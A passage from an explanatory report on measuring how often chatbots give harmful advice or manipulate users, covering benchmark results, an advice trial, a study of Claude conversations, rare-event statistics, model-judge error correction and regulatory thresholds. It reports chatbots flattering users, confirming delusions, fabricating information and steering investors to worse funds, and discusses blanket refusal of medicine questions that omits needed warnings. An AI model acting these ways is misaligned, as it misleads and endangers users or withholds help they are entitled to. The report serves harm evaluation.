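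Each model answered under six conditions, some of which included material to read along with the question. The table shows averages over all the models for four of the conditions, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Material provided | Correct answers | High-risk errors | High-risk share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% |
| Reference text from one search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
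| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% |
| Explanation written by a clinician | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% |

Wind and colleagues conclude that safety did not follow accuracy. The multi-step search results support this, since that method produced more correct answers than the single search and also slightly more high-risk errors. But accuracy and safety were still loosely related. The share of errors that were high-risk stayed between 40% and 47%, so most of the improvement in safety with the clinician's explanation came from making fewer errors of any kind.

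The case for separate measurement is stronger for what the researchers call dangerous overconfidence, where a model consistently chooses a dangerous wrong answer when asked the same question repeatedly. This affected 5.7% of answers after the single search and 8.0% after the multi-step one. But a model can be consistent without sounding confident, so the increase doesn't show that patients would find the answers more convincing.

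#### The effect of size

The study gives much weaker evidence about model size. The researchers attributed 45% of the variation in high-risk errors to the material provided and 8% to the model's family (Llama or Qwen, for example). They take this as a sign that good evidence matters more than scale.

But a family contains models of many sizes, and differences within a family, such as between a small Qwen and a large one, fall into the about 43% of variation that neither cause explains. Size could account for much of that or very little. The 45% is also high partly because the clinician wrote the explanations knowing the correct answers, which no real user could do.

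The researchers also let groups of three models vote. When given no material, a group of models with 24 to 32 billion parameters made high-risk errors on 9 of 200 questions (4.5%). A group of much larger models, including two with 70 billion and 675 billion parameters, made them on 15 (7.5%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the largest models are the safest. Wind and colleagues call their analysis of size purely descriptive because the models also differ in training data and safety training.

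#### A few questions caused nearly half the danger

When the models had no material, 15 of the 200 questions accounted for about 46% of all high-risk errors, and on one question 33 of the 34 models chose a dangerous answer. Replacing those 15 questions with easier ones would have cut the average rate from 12% to nearly 6% without changing any model. The 12% therefore depends as much on the questions as on the models, and a hospital whose cases differ from the test could see a very different rate.

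Chatbot audits also provide little evidence about answers to the average health question. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 19.6% of answers in one audit were highly problematic and another 30% were somewhat problematic. The auditors asked about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance because misinformation about these topics is common. That is a sensible way to find failures, but the rates may not hold for other health questions.

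The wording of a question also matters. Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support* describes a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which chatbots often failed to recognise false health claims written in confident, medical-sounding language. Someone who pastes an official-looking falsehood into a chatbot may therefore get back what appears to be a second opinion supporting it.

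### Figures with different meanings

The table sets the main results side by side, with what each is a share of.

| Source and model | Result | Share of | Definition of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro | 65% switched fund, 35% with cards | people who preferred the other fund | none, since either fund could suit someone |
| Greubel and colleagues, GPT-5 mini | 29.3 points more than without advice | investors whom it steered to the worse fund | choosing a fund that always pays less |
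| Sabour and colleagues, GPT-4o | 61.4%, or 28.3% with a neutral assistant | hypothetical purchase decisions | switching to an option designed to be harmful |
| Petrova and Burden, eight models | 0% to 41% | simulated conversations | a score of 7 or more for putting sales before safety |
| Wind and colleagues, 34 models | 12.0% without material | answers to exam questions | a wrong answer that could plausibly hurt a patient |
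| Hedrih, several chatbots | 19.6% | answers on topics prone to misinformation | an answer rated highly problematic |

Only the experiment in which one fund was always worse measured extra bad decisions by people with something at stake, and it tested a single model that always tried to persuade them. Multiplying its 29.3-point increase in bad decisions by Grok's 45% failure rate in finance, for example, would not give a harm rate for Grok, because the two figures describe different models, products and kinds of failure.

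The harm from advice also depends on who receives it. Gemini 3 Pro told a simulated customer with diabetes that a high-sugar supplement was perfectly safe for their condition. For most other customers, the same supplement might have been only a waste of money. A rater who didn't know about the diabetes could reasonably judge the recommendation harmless. Ratings made without details of the user will therefore miss harm to people whose circumstances make them most vulnerable.

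A chatbot can also do harm by leaving out advice that someone needs. A chatbot that refuses every question about medicines gets a perfect score on a test that counts only dangerous statements, even if someone it refused was about to take two drugs that should never be combined. To count that harm, researchers have to decide in advance what a good answer should contain, such as a warning about the combination, and record omissions as well as false statements. Stricter safety training could reduce false statements while increasing omissions.

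## Why a low harm rate can matter and how well it can be known

A chatbot that gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a thousand may still injure many people if enough people use it. A rate that low is also hard to measure, because a test needs thousands of conversations to find a few failures, and mistakes in grading those conversations can easily outnumber the real failures.

### The argument from scale

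The case for worrying about a low harm rate rests on three premises:

1. People have so many conversations with chatbots that even rare failures happen often.
2. Some failures do severe or irreversible damage.
3. Some people act on what a chatbot tells them, even when the stakes are high.

If all three are true, a small rate produces many serious harms. The expected total is:

**expected harm = conversations × rate × uptake × damage × severity**

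The middle three factors are the steps from harmful advice or persuasion to damage. Uptake is the share of people who act on what the chatbot tells them, and severity is the average size of the harm.

The table works through two cases. All the figures are assumptions, and only the two for uptake have any basis in experiments.

| | Medical case | Financial case |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per day | 1 million about medicines | 500,000 about where to invest |
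| Rate | 0.1% contain dangerous advice | 0.1% argue for a fund with needlessly high fees |
| Uptake | 60% follow the advice | 30% buy the fund because of it |
| Damage | 5% of those need hospital treatment | all of those pay the extra fees |
| Severity | 3 days in hospital | $250 |
| Total per day | 30 people, 90 days in hospital | 150 people, $37,500 |

Over a year, that amounts to about 11,000 people in hospital and almost $14 million in fees. The 30% is close to the increase in bad choices that Greubel and colleagues measured when a chatbot promoted the worse of two funds. The 60% comes from a trial at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which more than 60% of participants reported following advice even when the stakes were high (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*).

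Average severity can hide the worst cases. If one in 100 of the investors moved their whole pension into the fund and lost $20,000 instead of $250, the daily loss would rise to about $67,000, and one or two people would bear nearly half of it.

The formula can also be turned around to find the highest rate that someone is willing to accept. If the limit in the medical case is one hospital admission per day, then:

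tolerable rate = 1 ÷ (1,000,000 × 0.60 × 0.05) = 1 in 30,000 conversations

The total harm a chatbot does depends on how many people use it as well as how safe it is. At the same harm rate, a chatbot with ten times as many users does ten times as much harm, so totals can't show which of two models is safer. They are more useful for deciding how much effort to put into prevention.

### A trial of everyday advice

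In the AISI trial, 2,302 people in Britain each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes in July 2025. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked about hobbies. A smaller model checked every reply before the participant saw it, and GPT-4o replaced any reply flagged as harmful. The researchers later read the flagged replies and concluded that 0.09% of all replies potentially contained harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 people (0.96%) would have received at least one of these replies.

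The share of people who received harmful advice is about 11 times the share of replies that contained it, because each person received many replies. Someone could truthfully say that the trial found harm in fewer than one reply in 1,000 or for about one person in 100. The risk also grows with repeated use. If each conversation carried an independent 0.96% risk, a person who had 20 of them would have about a 17% chance of receiving harmful advice at least once.

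With only 22 cases, the true share of people could plausibly be from 0.6% to 1.4%. The researchers read only the replies that the checker had flagged, so they didn't count any harmful replies that it missed. The experts who rated the examples used to train the checker also agreed little about what is harmful, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.11 on mental health to 0.35 on medical questions. Instructions to follow best practice and stay safe did not clearly reduce the rate of harmful replies, although a trial with so few cases could have missed even a large reduction.

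#### Whether people act on advice

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. Nobody checked whether participants in either group had done so. The hobbies figure suggests that much of the reported advice-following reflects a general willingness to try suggestions, or to say so in a survey.

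The filter kept harmful replies from participants, so the trial can't show how often people follow harmful advice. They may well follow it less often than the advice they did see. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice when an AI system justified it badly. The 60% in the medical case could therefore be too high, though dangerous advice may come with a convincing justification.

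People often follow advice only partly. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions chose a portfolio, received an aggressive or a cautious recommendation from an AI model, and then revised their choice. They moved towards the recommendation but combined it with their own judgment. Someone who moves halfway towards a bad portfolio suffers roughly half the loss, so a yes-or-no measure of whether people followed the advice would misstate the harm. Two frontier models also gave substantially different recommendations when given the same information, so the risk a saver took depended partly on which model gave the advice.

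Advice can also make people less cautious. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with access to AI advice were less willing to withhold an answer, even when the advice was wrong and they earned more for being accurate. A patient who would otherwise have admitted being unsure and asked a pharmacist might instead rely on the AI's advice.

#### People who would have got worse anyway

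The AISI trial also measured symptoms of depression and anxiety, which had got noticeably worse in 6% to 8% of participants by the follow-up. The share was about the same whether participants had discussed a personal problem or a hobby. Many people who get worse after talking to a chatbot would therefore have got worse without it, so individual stories can't show how much the chatbot contributed.

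However, the trial can't rule out a small effect. The control group had only about 250 people, so chatbot advice could have harmed an extra 1% of participants without producing a detectable difference. In a population of millions, that would be tens of thousands of people or more.

### Rare failures in real conversations

The trial covered one short conversation per person, with volunteers who mostly had everyday problems. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use instead, using Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they studied summaries of groups of similar conversations.

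They looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. Transcripts rarely show what happened to the user afterwards, so most of the results concern the potential for disempowerment. A conversation has severe potential to distort beliefs if, for example, Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot or makes up information.

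| Finding | Share of conversations | Number per day at 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% | 300,000 |

Sharma and colleagues assume 100 million conversations per day to illustrate the scale, and they consider this figure conservative. They also think the second and third rows are probably underestimates, because someone who acts on bad guidance and regrets it may never return to the conversation to say so. Some users who came to believe in a conspiracy ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most of them still held the belief at the end of the conversation.

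These figures are not rates of harmful persuasion. Claude most often distorted beliefs by enthusiastically agreeing with what the user already thought, and rarely by making things up. This agreement is persuasion if it strengthens the belief. But in most of the third row's cases, Claude may not have persuaded the user of anything. These users sent messages that Claude had drafted for them, sometimes to a partner, and then felt that the words weren't their own.

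#### What an average hides

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment. The share was about 5% for health and wellness, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. If more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall even if nobody got better advice. The overall rate can therefore be low while the rate in conversations about health or relationships is much higher.

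Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which fits the experiments where training for approval taught models to mislead. Among conversations users submitted as feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though the kinds of people who submit feedback may have changed.

### Objections to the argument

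#### Human advisers also mislead people

Doctors, brokers and friends give bad advice too, so a chatbot causes only the harm it adds to what people would have suffered without it. Suppose the million people in the medical case would otherwise have asked friends or searched the web, and 25 of them would have ended up in hospital. The chatbot then adds only 5 of the 30 daily admissions. If 40 would have ended up in hospital, the chatbot prevents 10 admissions per day.

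This objection is correct, and an estimate that leaves out the comparison will usually overstate the harm. But the chatbot doesn't always do better in that comparison. In the experiment with two funds, a chatbot steered more investors to the worse fund than human advisers on commission did. Asking a second chatbot may not help either, because different chatbots can make the same mistake, as on the radiology question that nearly every model got dangerously wrong.

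#### Benefits count as well

A chatbot that harms 30 people per day may help many more. Suppose it also persuades some users to seek urgent treatment they would have put off, and this keeps 100 people per day out of hospital. The chatbot then prevents a net 70 admissions per day.

The benefits are a good reason to keep the chatbot, but its mistakes should still be corrected if that can be done without losing the benefits. The benefits matter most when a fix would also block useful advice. A strict filter that prevented 20 of the 30 injuries but also blocked 30 of the 100 useful warnings would put 10 more people in hospital each day. A developer that measured only harmful advice would count this filter as a success.

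Claims of benefit need evidence as much as claims of harm do. In the AISI trial, people who discussed their problems were no better off two to three weeks later than those who talked about hobbies.

#### Persuasion in a laboratory may not carry over to daily life

Simon points out that the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot. He argues that outside the laboratory, the hard part is getting someone's attention and then changing a view they already hold.

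This is a strong objection to predictions about political campaigns, which have to reach people who would rather be doing something else. But the advantage may persist even there. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

The objection is much weaker for advice. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine is already paying attention and may have no firm view, so neither obstacle Simon describes would protect them much.

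Some evidence indicates that advice changes behaviour less than surveys suggest. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. They preferred AI advice to human advice, but neither changed their decisions. However, the model's instructions gave it no side to argue for, so the study is a poor test of how much a chatbot with an aim could influence people.

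The objections reduce the expected total, perhaps by a lot, but they don't show that it is small. If uptake in the medical case were 6% instead of 60%, there would still be three hospital admissions per day, or about 1,100 per year.

### What a test with no failures can rule out

Suppose a laboratory runs *n* independent test conversations and finds no harm. If the true harm rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

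(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If the true rate were any higher, the test would have found at least one harmful conversation more than 95% of the time. This approximation is called the rule of three.

| Test conversations, none harmful | 95% upper bound | Harmful conversations this allows per day, out of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
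| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |

APE tests whether models attempt harmful persuasion on 100 extreme topics. A model that makes no attempt on any of them could still have a true rate of up to 3% on similar topics, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that dangerous medical advice occurs in fewer than one in 30,000 conversations, a laboratory would need to test about 90,000 conversations and find none containing such advice.

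The rule assumes that the conversations are independent and resemble real use. Replies to the same person are not independent, because a chatbot that misleads someone once is likely to continue. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is:

effective trials = replies ÷ (1 + (replies per person − 1) × correlation)

If 2,000 replies go to 100 people and replies to the same person have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only about as much information as 190 independent replies, and the upper bound on the harm rate rises from 0.15% to about 1.6%. A larger sample also can't make up for testing the wrong kind of conversation. If nobody in the test is in a crisis, even a million harmless conversations provide little evidence about how the chatbot treats people who are.

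Comparing two models takes many conversations too. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a laboratory needs about 47,000 conversations with each model. In a typical test with a few hundred conversations per model, the laboratory would probably see no harm from either, and couldn't tell whether the frontier model was twice or half as dangerous as the small one.

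### How a judge's mistakes distort a low rate

Nobody can read 47,000 conversations carefully at a reasonable cost, so researchers use model judges. A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones that it leaves alone. Suppose that a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and that 0.1% of 100,000 conversations are harmful:

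- Of the 100 harmful conversations, the judge flags 90.
- Of the 99,900 harmless conversations, it wrongly flags 999.

The judge flags 1,089 conversations, or about 1.1%, which is 11 times the true rate. Only 8% of the flagged conversations are harmful. This problem doesn't show up in the judge's accuracy, because it is right about almost 99% of all conversations.

#### Correcting the rate

If researchers know the judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can work backwards from the flagged rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

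**true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

In the example, this gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001, or 0.1%, as it should.

The correction works much less well when researchers have to estimate specificity. If they estimate it at 99.2%, the corrected rate is 0.32%, more than three times the true figure. If they estimate it at 98.9%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the corrected rate is negative whenever the flagged rate is lower than the assumed rate of false alarms. Measuring a specificity of 99% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 harmless conversations with reliable human labels, and even then the corrected rate could be anywhere from about zero to 0.2%.

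Weak judges increase the uncertainty. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the variance of the corrected rate grows with the inverse square of sensitivity + specificity − 1. The correction widens the margin of error by a factor of about 1.1 for the judge in the example, and by a factor of 2.5 for a judge with 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

#### Checking the flags by hand

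The AISI researchers avoided most of this problem by reading the flagged replies themselves. In the example, people would read 1,089 conversations instead of 100,000 and find 90 of the 100 harmful ones. Reading them removes the false alarms but doesn't recover the 10 harmful conversations the judge missed. The number of misses is also hard to estimate, because only about one in 9,900 unflagged conversations is harmful.

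Researchers can estimate sensitivity by giving the judge replies they know are harmful, but those may be easier to recognise than real ones. AISI's checker classified 96% of test examples correctly. The test contained about as many harmful examples as harmless ones, and it left out replies of middling harm and those on which experts clearly disagreed. The checker may well have missed a larger share of harmful replies in the trial than in the test.

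A judge with low sensitivity can make a system look perfectly safe. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in AI agents handling transactions. Without separate human checks, a flag rate of zero from such a judge puts no upper limit on the true rate. Even if those checks showed a sensitivity of 20%, zero flags in 3,000 conversations would give an upper bound of 3 ÷ (3,000 × 0.20) = 0.5%, compared with the 0.1% that the rule of three gives for a perfect judge.

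The study of Claude conversations is so large that chance hardly affects its rates, but the classifier's mistakes could. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but that check counts a conversation as a match even if the classifier rated it severe and a person would have called it moderate. If the classifier wrongly rated 0.05% of conversations as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076% rated severe. The study could also have missed cases, because the initial screening discarded just over 10% of the conversations it should have kept. The estimate of 76,000 conversations per day is therefore better read as a rough order of magnitude.

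#### Comparing models with an imperfect judge

A judge may make more mistakes on one model than on another, which distorts a comparison more than equal mistakes would. Suppose that a small model and a frontier model both manipulate people in 1% of conversations, and that the judge never raises a false alarm. If it catches 90% of the small model's crude attempts and 60% of the frontier model's subtler ones, it flags 0.9% of the small model's conversations and 0.6% of the frontier model's. The frontier model's measured rate is then a third lower, although both models manipulate people equally often.

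*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) therefore corrects the rate in each experimental condition separately. It also examines how easily labelling mistakes could overturn three differences between conditions, each based on 600 labels. Changing seven labels erased a difference of 2.3 percentage points. If each condition's rate could be wrong by five points, only the largest difference, of 16.7 points, was certain to keep its direction. When models' harm rates are around 0.1%, the differences between them are far smaller than any of these, so measuring them requires an exceptionally accurate judge or human labels.

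### Legal and company thresholds

Regulators and developers also have to decide how much harmful persuasion is too much, but none of the main European rules or company frameworks sets a maximum harm rate.

#### European rules

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, so the threshold depends on how severe the harm is rather than how often it happens. A system that ruins a few people could meet it, while one that costs millions of people a dollar each might not. Honest mistakes, such as stating a wrong dose, would mostly fall outside the ban because they involve no manipulative or deceptive technique.

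The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess. Each developer should define its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could both follow the code and accept very different amounts of manipulation.

#### Google

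Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably result in additional expected harm "at severe scale". The baseline for additional harm is a world without generative AI, which addresses the objection that human advisers also mislead people. The framework gives no number for "substantially" or "severe".

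Google DeepMind (2026) says its experiments measure both how often a model manipulates and how well it does so, but the threshold depends on what a model can do. The threshold also covers only deliberate misuse, so a chatbot that accidentally gave bad medical advice would not reach it, however often it did so. For some other dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons, Google has added a lower level for harm that is significant but not severe. Manipulation has no such level, although one likely form of harm from it is thousands of moderate losses spread over many users.

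Google can still release a model that reaches the threshold if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It considers, among other things, whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected, since its own release would then add little risk. That reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer followed it, they could all release dangerous models, each correctly noting that other dangerous models were already public.

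#### OpenAI

OpenAI used to have a threshold for persuasion. The highest level in its first framework, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, required content persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests, which means a success rate close to 100%. A model that could talk one person in ten into a ruinous investment would have fallen far short of that level, even with millions of users.

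OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced that version and focuses on severe harm in three areas, none of which is persuasion. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a society-wide response, but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from tracking the risk.

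The framework may soon change again. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026 after a security breach involving one of its models, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company was still applying the existing framework to its new model in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September.

#### What a numerical limit would need

A single maximum rate for every chatbot would be hard to justify. Under the assumptions of the medical case, a chatbot with a million conversations per day could give dangerous advice in one conversation in 30,000 and stay within a limit of one hospital admission per day. A small app with 1,000 conversations per day could give dangerous advice in one conversation in 30 under the same limit. Each conversation with the app would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of putting the user in hospital, which few people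 would accept.

A workable standard would therefore have to limit both the total number of people harmed and the risk to each user. It would also have to specify which users the limits cover, since a chatbot could meet both limits on average and still be dangerous for people in a crisis.
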